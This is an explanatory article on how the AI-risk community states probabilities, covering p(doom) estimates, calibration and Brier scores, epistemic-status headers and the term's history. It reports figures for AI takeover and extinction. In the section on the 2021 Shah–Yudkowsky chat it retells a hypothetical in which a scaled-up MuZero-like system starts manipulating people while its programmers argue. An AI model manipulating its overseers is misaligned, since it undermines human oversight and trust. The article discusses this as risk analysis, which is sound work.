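# Stated Probabilities, Epistemic-Status Labels and p(doom) in the AI-Risk Community

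## Degrees of belief as percentages

People who discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often state how strongly they believe something as a number. The practice grew up among rationalists, a community that gathers on the internet forum LessWrong, and among AI safety researchers. If asked whether governments will sign a treaty on AI by 2030, one of them may answer "I'd say 30%". An essay may open with "Epistemic status: fairly confident", a short note on how sure the author is and how the author reached the view. People may also ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.

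The term p(doom) began as forum shorthand, but by 2026 people well outside the forum were discussing such numbers. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wondered how he would face his grandson if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, a view he said "in some circles is not an extreme position".

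### What the 30% means

A weather office that gives a 30% chance of rain can point to many similar days in the past, about 30% of which had rain. Probability in this sense is a long-run frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. No such frequency exists for human extinction by AI, which has never happened and would leave no one to record it. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) compares it with the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are based on more than a hundred years of aviation records.

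Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and it also applies to elections and wars, each of which happens only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, for which the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1, however fair the coin. Richard von Mises, who built one of the main frequency theories, accepted this consequence. He held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us", and p(doom) is meaningless by the same standard.

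The percentages in AI-risk discussions are credences, or degrees of belief. The classic way to define a credence is through betting. If your credence in an event is 30%, then 30 pence is the price at which you would as happily buy as sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. Credences must also be consistent with one another. Someone who gives 30% to an event and 80% to its opposite would pay £1.10 for a pair of tickets that is certain to return £1. The more permissive followers of this approach require little more than this consistency and a rule for updating on new evidence, so one person can say 1% and another 90% about the same future without either being inconsistent.

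Some people who give these numbers admit that they are guesses. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, put the danger at 10–20% in a CNN interview in August 2026. In the same interview, quoted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), he said that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess".

A guessed probability can still inform a decision. Gowers estimates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is a thousandth of the world's population, and calculating it doesn't require an observed frequency.

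### Conditional and unconditional numbers

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another happens. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, gave a p(doom) of 50% in October 2026, on the assumption that someone builds artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. An unconditional probability averages over everything that might happen first, including the possibility that nobody builds it:

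P(doom) = P(doom if superintelligence) × P(superintelligence) + P(doom if none) × P(none)

The philosopher Toby Ord published both a conditional and an unconditional estimate in 2020. AI Impacts, a research project that keeps a table of such estimates, lists him as giving a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) by 2120, and a 20% chance that humanity will fail to survive in charge of its own future if something more intelligent than people appears this century. The outcomes and dates differ slightly, but the figures fit if Ord thought there was about a 50% chance of such an arrival, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Reading only the 20% figure would make Ord seem twice as worried as reading only the 10% figure.

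An unconditional probability also depends on how the forecaster expects people to respond to the risk. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led a team at OpenAI, put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, taking into account the efforts he expected people to make to prevent one. He thought it might be 50% with no policy effort at all.

### Calibration and the Brier score

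Credences are useful only if people can check them, which they can do over many questions. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* mention that a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose it rains on two days out of four. Ann says 50% every day and is perfectly calibrated. Ben says 90% before each wet day and 10% before each dry one. He is less well calibrated, because it rained on all of his 90% days instead of nine in ten, but his forecasts are more useful for planning because they distinguish wet days from dry ones.

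In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a score, in a weather journal, that captures the difference. Count the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For a forecast of 70% rain:

- If it rains: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- If it stays dry: (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49

Ann's average score is 0.25 and Ben's is 0.01. Because the errors are squared, forecasters also get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more decisive, she can expect a worse score of 0.25.

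### Why the score comes too late for p(doom)

A rain forecaster learns the outcome every day, but some forecasts about AI take a decade to resolve. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". That forecast comes due in September 2036. If humanity is still here, a flat 10% forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01 (lower is better), and a colleague's forecast of 1% would score 0.0001. The difference is very weak evidence that the colleague's forecast was better, because events with a 10% chance fail to happen nine times in ten. If humanity is gone, the 10% forecast would score 0.81, but nobody would be left to calculate it. Survival would be strong evidence only against forecasts near certainty, such as 99.9% by a given date, which would score 0.998.

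Any decision the number was supposed to inform will also have been made before 2036. Even for ordinary rare events, a reliable Brier score can require more than a thousand forecasts, and forecasts of extinction can be scored against at most one outcome.

Bets can also be a poor measure of belief. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The price he accepted is not useful evidence of his credence, because he could never have spent the winnings.

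Forecasters can build up a record on nearer questions instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a 2021 contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, in which professional forecasters predicted how well the best AI model would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. Their record in that first round was poor, and they underestimated progress on both tests. But this record is only about the speed of AI progress, and someone could be excellent at predicting test scores and still have no idea whether a very capable system would turn on its makers.

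### What "doom" covers

Scoring also requires everyone to agree on what would count as the event, but speakers use "doom" for at least three outcomes.

**Extinction** means that no humans are left. **AI takeover** means that AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes, though they need not kill everyone. **Existential catastrophe** is the widest term, covering both extinction and the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, as under a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Grey and Segerie distinguish it from a catastrophic risk, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's people or more but allows recovery. The Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, was a recoverable catastrophe.

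"X-risk" usually abbreviates "existential risk" in the broad sense, but Gowers says he will use it only for extinction by AI.

How much this matters is plainest in Christiano's 2023 figures, because he gave several at once:

- AI takeover: 22%
- Most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete: 20%
- Humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years: 46%

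The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death by other routes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for ruin of some other kind, such as a permanent dystopia. Takeover and mass death only partly overlap, since he put the chance of a takeover that kills most people at 11%. Grey and Segerie's list of p(doom) values gives only the 46%. An equally faithful list could have used 20%, his total for mass death, or 22%, his figure for takeover, and he would have looked less than half as pessimistic.

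Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a much lower p(doom) than Christiano, but near-term extinction makes up a larger share of it. In August 2025 he gave a p(doom) of about 12% and at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050, so extinction within 25 years accounts for at least three quarters of his total. Christiano's corresponding share is at most 43% (20 out of 46), and that includes scenarios in which most people die but humanity does not go extinct.

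### The spread of published figures

News reports tend to conflate these outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction next to a 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but Amodei's figure was for things going "really, really badly". The table lists six estimates and the question each one answers.

| Who | Date | Figure | For what | Listed by |
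|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta | April 2024 | under 0.01% | "doom", with no outcome or deadline in the list | Grey and Segerie |
| Toby Ord | 2020 | 10% | existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | AI Impacts |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Shendruk |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly", no deadline | Axios |
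| Nate Soares, co-author of a book on AI extinction | 2021 | 77% | existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced, planning AI | AI Impacts |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | by September 2025 | 99.9% | "doom", with no outcome or deadline in the list | Grey and Segerie |

The highest figure is about ten thousand times the lowest, partly because the questions differed. Ord and Hubinger gave similar figures, but Ord's covered a century and included disasters that humanity could survive, while Hubinger's covered ten years and counted only the death of everyone, so Hubinger is considerably more alarmed.

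Differences in wording cannot explain the whole spread, however. Commenting on Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, Soares put the probability of existential catastrophe by 2070 at 77%. Carlsmith's own 2022 estimate, for the same outcome and deadline, was greater than 10%. Unless Carlsmith meant a number far above 10%, the two men disagree about the risk itself.

Even the most extreme estimates vary between sources. The campaign group PauseAI describes LeCun's estimate as "less likely than an asteroid", whereas Scribner has him calling p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The nuclear comparison sets a much looser limit, since someone could put the chance of nuclear war at several percent and still agree with it. Scribner gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%, while Grey and Segerie give 99.9%, which implies a ten times greater chance that humanity escapes.

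One person can also hold two estimates at once. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Hinton in 2024 putting the risk at "more than 50 percent", though his figure elsewhere is 10–20%. The higher number was his independent impression, what he would believe from the arguments alone. The lower was his all-things-considered view, after giving weight to the many informed people who worry less than he does.

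Figures also change as other people repeat them. Grey and Segerie list Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, at 50%. But in August 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming transformative AI arrived very soon. Hubinger's forecast changed within about a week. Shendruk quotes it correctly, "within the next decade", but a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030, which moves the deadline six years earlier.

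## Epistemic-status headers

An epistemic-status header covers a whole text, whereas a p(doom) is a credence in a single event. The habit of writing these headers began with a blogger who had changed his mind about some of his old posts and didn't want to delete them.

### From muflax to Scott Alexander

By 2011 the pseudonymous blogger muflax was marking his pages with an "epistemic state". In *Epistemic State*, muflax (2011) explained that he couldn't leave his old texts up unmarked because "someone might think I still endorsed them". He also used the markers to notice when he changed his mind, which he thought was valuable.

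A LessWrong user called quanticle listed muflax's few categories years later, in a comment on *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status* (Raemon, 2018), as "strongly believed", "partially believed" and "not believed". The page where muflax explains the system is labelled just "believed", so the wording may have varied. He used other tags for texts that made no real claims. "Log" marked a description of what had happened, without judgment. "Emotional" marked ideas so tied up with a feeling that he had to write them down before he could examine them. "Fiction" marked fiction, though he said in a footnote that he believed some aspects of it.

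Gwern Branwen, who publishes long essays at Gwern.net, writes in *About This Website* that he "stole the idea" from muflax. He kept muflax's labels "log", "emotional" and "fiction" and replaced the rest with a scale of eight words: certain, highly likely, likely, possible, unlikely, highly unlikely, remote and impossible. Seven come from the Kesselman List of Estimative Words, and Gwern chose "possible" to replace Kesselman's clumsier "chances a little better [or less]". The list's vocabulary, according to quanticle, comes from National Intelligence Estimates, reports in which American intelligence analysts judge how likely events are.

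muflax had used the label to say whether he stood by a text, but Gwern used his new scale to rate roughly how probable he thought its ideas were. An author can therefore publish an essay marked "unlikely" without embarrassment, and Gwern says an unlikely idea may deserve a close look if the benefit would be large enough. He first called the label a "belief" tag and later a "confidence" tag. The older name still appears in *Belief*, a page on another personal site whose owner copied the scale word for word.

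Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Slate Star Codex was popular with rationalists, dropped the list and worded his headers freely. They ranged from "total conjecture" to "pretty good, but I make no claim this is original", according to *Epistemic Disclosure*, a short guide to the practice. quanticle thought Alexander used them only as disclaimers on wildly speculative posts, but the second example doesn't fit that description.

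Other people copied Alexander's version. Raemon was pleased in *Epistemic Effort* (November 2016) that the header had "hit a critical mass of adoption" on LessWrong. It also spread to blogs with no tie to the forum. One blogger announced the feature in a post called *Epistemic Status*, admitted to "shamelessly stealing this idea from the rationalist community", and labelled the post "extremely confident".

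By 2022 headers were common on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. An explainer called *Epistemic status* appeared there that year because newcomers were confused by the phrase. Its writer asked people to link the phrase to an explanation whenever they used it, so links to the explainer give a rough idea of who still uses the phrase. Nine posts from 2025 link to the explainer, most of them on LessWrong. Five are about "lock-in", the worry that AI could help make a bad state of the world permanent, and in one the writer asks how likely people now alive are to face futures of extreme suffering. Gwern's house style still prescribed Kesselman's words for probabilities in 2026.

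### What a header can report

The EA Forum explainer uses Urban Dictionary's definition of epistemic status, which covers how confident the author is, how much reputation the author will stake on the text, and what tests the thesis has passed. The headers the explainer collects from the forum cover several other things as well.

| What the header reports | Example from the EA Forum |
|---|---|
| Confidence | "Pretty confident. But also, enthusiasm on the verge of partisanship" |
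| Effort | About five hours on the original task and three on editing |
| Source of the knowledge | One year in a junior consulting job, on five projects for different clients |
| Checks by other people | A few people read it and all agreed with the argument |
| Bias | "I am engaging in highly motivated reasoning" |
| Purpose of the text | A "rambling, sometimes sentimental, sometimes ranting" look back at ten years of trying to do good |
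| Nothing | "Divine revelation" |

The consultant's header is probably the most useful in the table, since it lets a security expert who has had twenty clients see why her experience might differ. She would learn much less from "Pretty confident" unless she already knew the author's record. Pattern, a commenter on Raemon's 2018 post, added uses that have little to do with knowledge, such as legal disclaimers ("I am not a nutritionist") and warnings that a post contains politics or heavy topology.

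Most of the explainer's examples express a lot of doubt, and its writer wanted more authors to state their beliefs confidently when they held them firmly.

In a long text, a single confidence note also fails to show which claims are in doubt. Suppose an essay's conclusion needs five independent claims to be true, and the author gives each of them 90%. The conclusion then gets 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A second author is certain of four claims and gives the fifth 60%. Both can accurately write "Epistemic status: 60%" at the top, but readers of the second essay should focus on the one doubtful claim, while in the first the doubt is spread evenly across all five. The explainer suggests naming the reasons that carry the most weight for you and putting separate notes on separate sections.

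Naming the source of a belief also helps people avoid counting the same evidence more than once. In the explainer's toy case, C believes a claim because A and B both do. A and B then notice that C agrees and become surer. But B believed it only because A did, so all three are relying on what A knew. If B and C had each said "I believe this mostly because A does" instead of just "80%", A and B would have had no reason to become surer.

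### Reporting the work behind a claim

In 2016, Raemon proposed that authors describe what they had done instead of stating their confidence. *Epistemic Effort* lists steps of increasing effort: mused about it, set a timer and thought for five minutes about possible flaws, talked it over with people whose judgement you respect, worked out how to test it, ran some test, reviewed the literature, ran a randomised controlled trial. Raemon gave the post a header reporting five minutes of serious thought, 45 minutes of writing and more than 80% confidence that the idea was worth trying. He had planned two paragraphs but wrote more because he felt he had to practise what he was proposing.

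Part of the aim was to make careful thinking a habit, with an easy first step and always a slightly harder one after it. He foresaw people gaming the system, for instance by trying something on a couple of friends and calling that a randomised trial.

In the comments, Abram Demski pointed out that "thought about it for 5 minutes" can make a well-founded idea look scatterbrained, because the note leaves out years of background knowledge. Another commenter gave the example of the economist Robin Hanson, whose five minutes on an economics question are probably worth more than an average undergraduate's five hours. Raemon replied that readers who know Hanson will allow for that, and that under the existing practice Hanson and a stranger would both just write "pretty confident". A third commenter objected that effort is not the same as testing, since people can put enormous effort into ideas they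 never check against facts. He preferred a rating of how hard the idea would be to prove wrong, from "trivial" to "never".

Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's former foundation, went further in its guidance on "reasoning transparency". Muehlhauser (2017), who wrote it, wants to help readers answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" He recommends stating confidence next to each major claim instead of at the top of the page, along with the kind of support the claim has. He lists eighteen kinds, including careful examination of studies the author feels qualified to assess, shallow skimming of studies the author feels only weakly able to assess, and "a vague impression".

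His examples show why a claim's probability and its support need separate notes. In a report on insomnia he wrote that regular, good sleep "seems likely" to matter for performance and public safety, meaning a probability above 50%, though he had not looked into the evidence. His colleague David Roodman used a statistical model to estimate a 0.70% chance of an extreme solar storm per decade, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0% to 11.6%. The storm is much less probable, but Roodman's estimate has far more work behind it. Gwern uses a single tag for both the strength of an essay's support and the probability that its main ideas are right.

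The foundation took the same approach to one of its central claims about AI. It estimated the chance of transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) within twenty years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". The foundation thus expected the 1% floor to hold up better under further argument than the 10% floor. Muehlhauser explains that the staff gave a probability here because the claim was a key premise in the case for spending money on AI risk, while "plausible" was enough for a side remark elsewhere.

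He is equally open about claims with almost no evidence behind them. When he guessed the costs of several sleep studies, with the largest at up to $50 million, he warned that the figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. In a report on consciousness, he told readers not to treat his four main assumptions as findings, because he had held them before he began.

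Muehlhauser's extreme example is a review of one malaria charity by the charity evaluator GiveWell, which has 125 endnotes. He thinks that level of documentation probably isn't worth the effort for most analysts. Even when an author follows *Reasoning transparency* and describes the support for a claim well, the reader still has to take the author's word for it. *Epistemic Legibility* is instead about how easily readers can check a claim themselves. An invented figure for England's GDP in 1700 is highly legible if the writer names the tax records and the method, because readers can look them up and find the mistake. "Historically, England was rich" is less legible because it gives them nothing to look up.

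### The 2018 debate on LessWrong

In August 2018 Raemon, who was helping to develop LessWrong, proposed building the header into the site. Authors would choose "Exploratory", "My Best Guess" or "Authoritative", or leave the field empty, and could add a comment.

A recent episode prompted the idea of a separate field for epistemic status. Sarah Constantin, a well-known blogger in the community, had written a post that sounded much more confident than she was. Some readers complained, and she answered that she found it harder to think when she had to keep asking whether each sentence would seem modest enough. Raemon thought this was common among rationalists, and that the field would let such writers state their doubt once and argue freely below it.

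quanticle supported the field only if the choices were fixed. Free text, in quanticle's view, had ruined the header, turning it into a place for authors to "signal how witty and subversive they are", and quanticle mostly ignored it. Fixed labels would let readers compare posts at a glance and let the software filter them. Raemon agreed that the joke headers were multiplying and that he would like to discourage them, but thought a single compulsory list would cost too much.

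The disagreement then moved to how much a reader can infer from a casual phrase. Adam Zerner defended the header "Casual", which he took to mean that the author had done little research and wasn't very confident, but wasn't especially doubtful either, since she would have mentioned that. Said Achmiz answered that only readers who share the author's background can infer this much. He had been reading LessWrong's writers since before the site existed and still often got lost. He thought outsiders would do worse, so he wanted a moratorium on free-text headers.

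Vladimir Nesov compared fixed labels to a multiple-choice test where every answer is slightly wrong but you have to endorse one. quanticle replied that losing nuance hurts the writer but helps the reader. That is a good argument for having a fixed list, but a weaker one for this list, because its three labels don't form a single scale. "Exploratory" describes a text's purpose, "My Best Guess" describes a belief, and "Authoritative" describes the author's standing or the amount of work. Someone who spent an afternoon exploring a question and reached a best guess could fairly choose either of the first two. ESRogs asked whether Raemon had tried the labels on a sample of existing posts, and he hadn't.

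Gordon Seidoh Worley disliked epistemic-status headers. His advice was to "just be a better writer" and deal with doubt in the body of the text. Working out how readers would take his words helped him think, and choosing words that fitted his confidence showed him what he believed. Constantin's experience was the reverse, so the debate couldn't settle which method produces better thinking. A site that required either method would hamper some of its writers.

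The field would also have made extra work for Constantin, Alexander and several other popular authors, who published first on their own blogs and would have had to fill it in separately on LessWrong. For explicit confidence, Raemon preferred a different feature, in which authors would attach probabilities to individual claims and readers could add their own. quanticle also liked that idea. Four years later, the EA Forum headers in the explainer were still free text, including "Divine revelation".

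### Do headers make readers more careful?

Another blogger, Devon Zuegel, wrote in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing* (2018) that she had begun adding headers as a hack, to publish "half-baked ideas that I'd otherwise not feel comfortable sharing". She had an essay arguing that totalitarian government might make sense at a very small scale, as in Singapore. It was well researched, but she could argue the opposite just as well, and it sat in a folder for years. When a friend asked about it, she noticed that she was happy to discuss the idea in conversation because she could mention how unsure she was, and she realised she could do the same on her blog.

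She later found that readers could also follow her reasoning to the exact point where they disagreed, and that critics of an idea no longer seemed to be attacking her. *Belief* makes a similar defence. Publishing something normally implies that you believe it, which discourages people from airing odd ideas, and a label cancels that implication. It doesn't do so completely, because a hostile reader can still conclude that anyone who publishes a heretical idea marked "unlikely" has somewhat heretical views.

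The fear there is that readers will ignore the label and hold the idea against its author. Ezra Klein, a co-founder of the news site Vox and a New York Times columnist, worried that the label would make readers trust the author more. He was speaking in 2021 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation in the effective altruism movement that gives career advice. Alexander and others, he said, would put "epistemic status, 60%" above "5,000 words of super aggressive argumentation". A reader might take the label as a reason for caution, but Klein suspected that many would instead think the author was so rational and self-critical that "actually now I believe him totally". He said he liked this community and wasn't picking on Alexander. He had seen the same thing in government, where the economist Larry Summers constantly asked colleagues what probability they put on a claim, and they made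 up figures such as 20% or 70%.

Robert Wiblin, the host, replied that any large group contains some people whom a criticism fits and others with nearly the opposite fault. That is true, but it doesn't address how a header affects readers. The 2022 explainer makes a substantial concession to Klein's side. It says that readers often accept an essay's conclusions too easily, especially when the author has status, even when the essay is labeled as only rough thoughts, and that the label can leave the author falsely confident of having warned them. It advises stating serious doubts in the body as well, more than once.

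That advice undoes much of what Raemon wanted from the header in 2018. He proposed the field so that authors could write forcefully and keep their doubts in one place, which quanticle described as the label's original purpose. So the combination Klein complained about, a modest line above thousands of confident words, is what the header was meant to allow. It serves readers well only if they still remember the 60% at the end of the essay.

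Klein's objection is stronger against a bare percentage, which can look like the product of a careful calculation, than against a note about effort. One commenter on the explainer suggested replacing the jargon with a plain "How sure I am of this", and gave the example of an author who was not very sure because it was 2:40 in the morning. Such a note seems unlikely to make anyone more credulous. A reader on the EA Forum who partly agreed with Klein proposed reporting changes in probability instead of levels, such as "this evidence moved me from 40% to 60%", so that others could see how much weight the author gave the evidence.

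Klein put his point as a question, and neither he nor Wiblin cited an experiment. Zuegel mentions "a lot of positive feedback" on her headers, which fits Klein's suspicion that readers reward them, although readers can admire her candour and still doubt her thesis. In 2016 Raemon thought a "serious" empirical test of his effort notes wasn't worth the trouble. He would have settled for an informal survey asking authors whether the notes had worked for them, though this would have provided little evidence about readers.

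A fairly simple experiment could test the header's effect on readers. Researchers could give the same essay to two randomly chosen groups, put "Epistemic status: 60%" above one group's copy, and ask everyone how likely the thesis is. If Klein is right, the group that saw the header will give the higher figure. A lower figure would not be enough to show that the header works, though. If readers averaged 85% without the header and 80% with it, the header would have closed only a fifth of the gap between their estimate and the author's 60%. Testing Worley's alternative would require a third group, who would read the essay with the doubts written into the body.

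## How p(doom) spread from a forum comment to the news

The term p(doom) appeared on LessWrong in 2009, two years before muflax explained his labels. Its first known user, a programmer called Tim Tyler, thought people's estimates of the probability were too high.

### Tim Tyler's complaint

On 25 May 2009 Tyler commented on a LessWrong post called "This Failing Earth", which he found gloomy. He wondered why p(doom) had "apparently been so consistently overestimated". By doom he meant the end of the world from any cause, not just AI. One of his examples was the Doomsday Clock, which scientists set to show how close they think humanity is to destroying itself. He said it had stood at about five minutes to midnight for over 50 years. Another example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who got plenty of attention for giving a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. Tyler suspected that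 some people announce the end of the world because they want to be the ones who save it.

Another commenter objected that the world's survival so far isn't evidence, since nobody would be here to discuss it if the world had ended. Tyler replied that he was pointing to how long the world had lasted, not to the fact that it was still here.

In 2010 Tyler used the term to criticise the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a donation-funded non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its best-known researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written much of LessWrong's early material. Tyler wrote that anyone interested in p(DOOM) would do badly to consult "a DOOM-mongering organisation, that wants your dollars to help them SAVE THE WORLD". Readers voted the comment down to −4.

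In a related exchange, Tyler argued that such organisations are a poor source for the number. Their founders are the people with the highest estimates. Once founded, the organisations want to grow, and donors give more when they think the danger is greater, so the organisations have a reason to promote a high number. He allowed that they might be sincere and might even help.

One defender answered that the institute's staff could earn five times as much elsewhere, and that their beliefs lowered their status. Another joked that charities for earthworms probably raised more money. Both replies address greed, which Tyler's argument doesn't depend on. If the people who join were the most worried to begin with, the organisation's average estimate will be high even if everyone in it is honest. One of his opponents conceded this and agreed that people should look at other sources too.

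### The gap from 2010 to 2021

A LessWrong commenter who searched for the phrase found no use of it between Tyler's 2010 comment and a conversation in November 2021. The commenter guessed that somebody had either reinvented it in that conversation or picked it up in private discussion shortly before. The search could have missed other uses, especially in speech or private chat, so nobody knows whether the later users got the term from Tyler. The term would have been easy to reinvent, because P( ) is the standard notation for a probability.

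*Not Even Wrong*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI and philosophy, describes p(doom) as an inside joke among rationalists at the end of the 2000s. The date fits Tyler, but "inside joke" doesn't fit very well, because he was making a serious complaint about the community's leading AI organisation, and the community didn't like it.

People were already giving numbers in those years without calling them p(doom). In an online argument with the novelist Greg Egan, Yudkowsky put the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity at "easily larger than 10%". He said he would stop working on AI and turn to other neglected dangers, such as nanotechnology, if someone could show him that the odds were under 1%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range of roughly 5% to 50% in a LessWrong question-and-answer post in May 2011. Alexander Kruel's series of interviews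 on AI risk, which appears in Gwern's *'x-risk' directory*, ran from 2011 to 2013. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Nate Soares, who would soon run MIRI, saw only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI.

According to a commenter on the EA Forum thread *stop talking about p doom*, the size of the number came to matter so much because of an objection to early arguments for working on extinction risk. Some of those arguments relied on the vast number of people who might live in the future. If there could be 10³⁵ of them, lowering the risk by one part in a billion billion would still save 10¹⁷ lives in expectation. Many people dismissed this as mathematical blackmail, since it could justify spending almost anything on almost any danger. The commenter says advocates then began to stress that the probability wasn't tiny, and their estimates tended to rise.

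The commenter gives no dates or figures, and concedes that some people had always had high estimates and that others may have reacted to progress in language models. Yudkowsky and Soares clearly belong to the first group. The theory may still explain why a newcomer would be asked for a number, since the older argument worked for any probability above zero and the newer one works only if the probability is substantial.

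### Rohin Shah, November 2021

The phrase came up again on 6 November 2021, in an online chat between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who edited a newsletter on the subject. MIRI published the log the following March as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022). It was the last in a series of such conversations.

Shah had asked for a concrete story of how AI leads to disaster. Yudkowsky told him to imagine a scaled-up version of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, trained on video games, text, images and robot tasks. In this story, it starts trying to manipulate people while its programmers argue about whether to let it trade stocks. Shah said he could see how this would end in catastrophe if the programmers weren't worried by the warning sign. He added in brackets that the point was "potentially cruxy for p(doom)", meaning that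 his estimate might depend on it.

Shah gave no figure and didn't explain the term. Yudkowsky replied by describing how DeepMind's staff would probably react, without asking what Shah meant, so he either knew the expression or found its meaning obvious.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, a month after the log came out, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. He argued that since survival was out of reach, people should try to help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

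Because of the date, some readers hoped he was joking. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, explained in a comment that only the title and the final answer were jokes, and Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed the comment.

Yudkowsky defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. The table shows how adding one bit changes different starting chances.

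| Chance of survival before | Odds before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18.2% | 8.2 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1.98% | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 | 1 |

Work in the bottom row adds very little in percentage points, but in bits it counts as much as work in the top row. The unit was meant to let a person who thinks humanity is almost certainly doomed still get something done. It was better for morale than for measuring lives saved, since someone counting expected survivors would value the top row about 167 times as highly as the bottom one. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when the chances seemed to be around 50%, where a given push moves the probability most.

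The post drew more than 500 comments. One reader swore at it and said the framing amounted to giving up. Another said it had finally persuaded them to try to solve alignment themselves. A reply called *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepted, for the sake of argument, that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but called the talk of dying demotivating. In card games, "outs" are the cards still in the deck that could turn a losing hand into a winning one.

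### Did the post start the number-trading?

A LessWrong user called Orthonormal later told Yudkowsky that p(doom) was a predictable result of the discussion this post began, because he had talked about success in terms of remote log odds. Orthonormal thought the post was worth this result, since it had also made the discussion more serious. Yudkowsky answered that the post was about fighting for changes in the log odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post whose writer had long assumed that Yudkowsky more or less coined the idea, records the exchange.

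Yudkowsky never stated humanity's chance of survival, as he says, but he described a project that doubles the chance as taking it "from 0% to 0%". If both figures are rounded to the nearest whole per cent, the starting chance must be below 0.25%, which makes p(doom) more than 99.75%. Bensinger warned readers not to take the 0% literally, but a reader who wanted a number could still easily get one from the post.

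Shah had used the term five months before the post, and commenters wrote "P(doom)" as if everyone knew what it meant. Bensinger, for example, pointed out that MIRI doesn't dictate its researchers' P(doom). A colleague of Yudkowsky's also told readers that most people working full-time on alignment had a far lower P(doom) than he did. When a prominent figure announces that everyone is going to die, others in the field will naturally be asked how far they agree, and a percentage is a quick way to answer.

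Yudkowsky traces the habit to an older one, trading "AI timelines" (guesses about when advanced AI would arrive) at parties. He says he spent two decades telling people to stop, and just as they seemed to be listening, they "invented 'p(doom)' to trade around instead". He thinks both numbers fill the same psychological role, which is one of his objections to p(doom).

The writer of the LessWrong post partly agreed with Orthonormal, but thought the deeper cause was a culture "that puts probabilities on things". The estimates from the 2010s support this, since Legg and Soares had both put numbers on the danger years before the "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022. Nobody has counted how often people exchanged such numbers before and after that post, so how much it sped up the practice is still a matter of opinion.

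### GPT-4 and the newspapers

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023. On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google and was warning about the technology he had helped to create. Journalists now had a famous scientist to quote, and news stories soon included estimates of p(doom).

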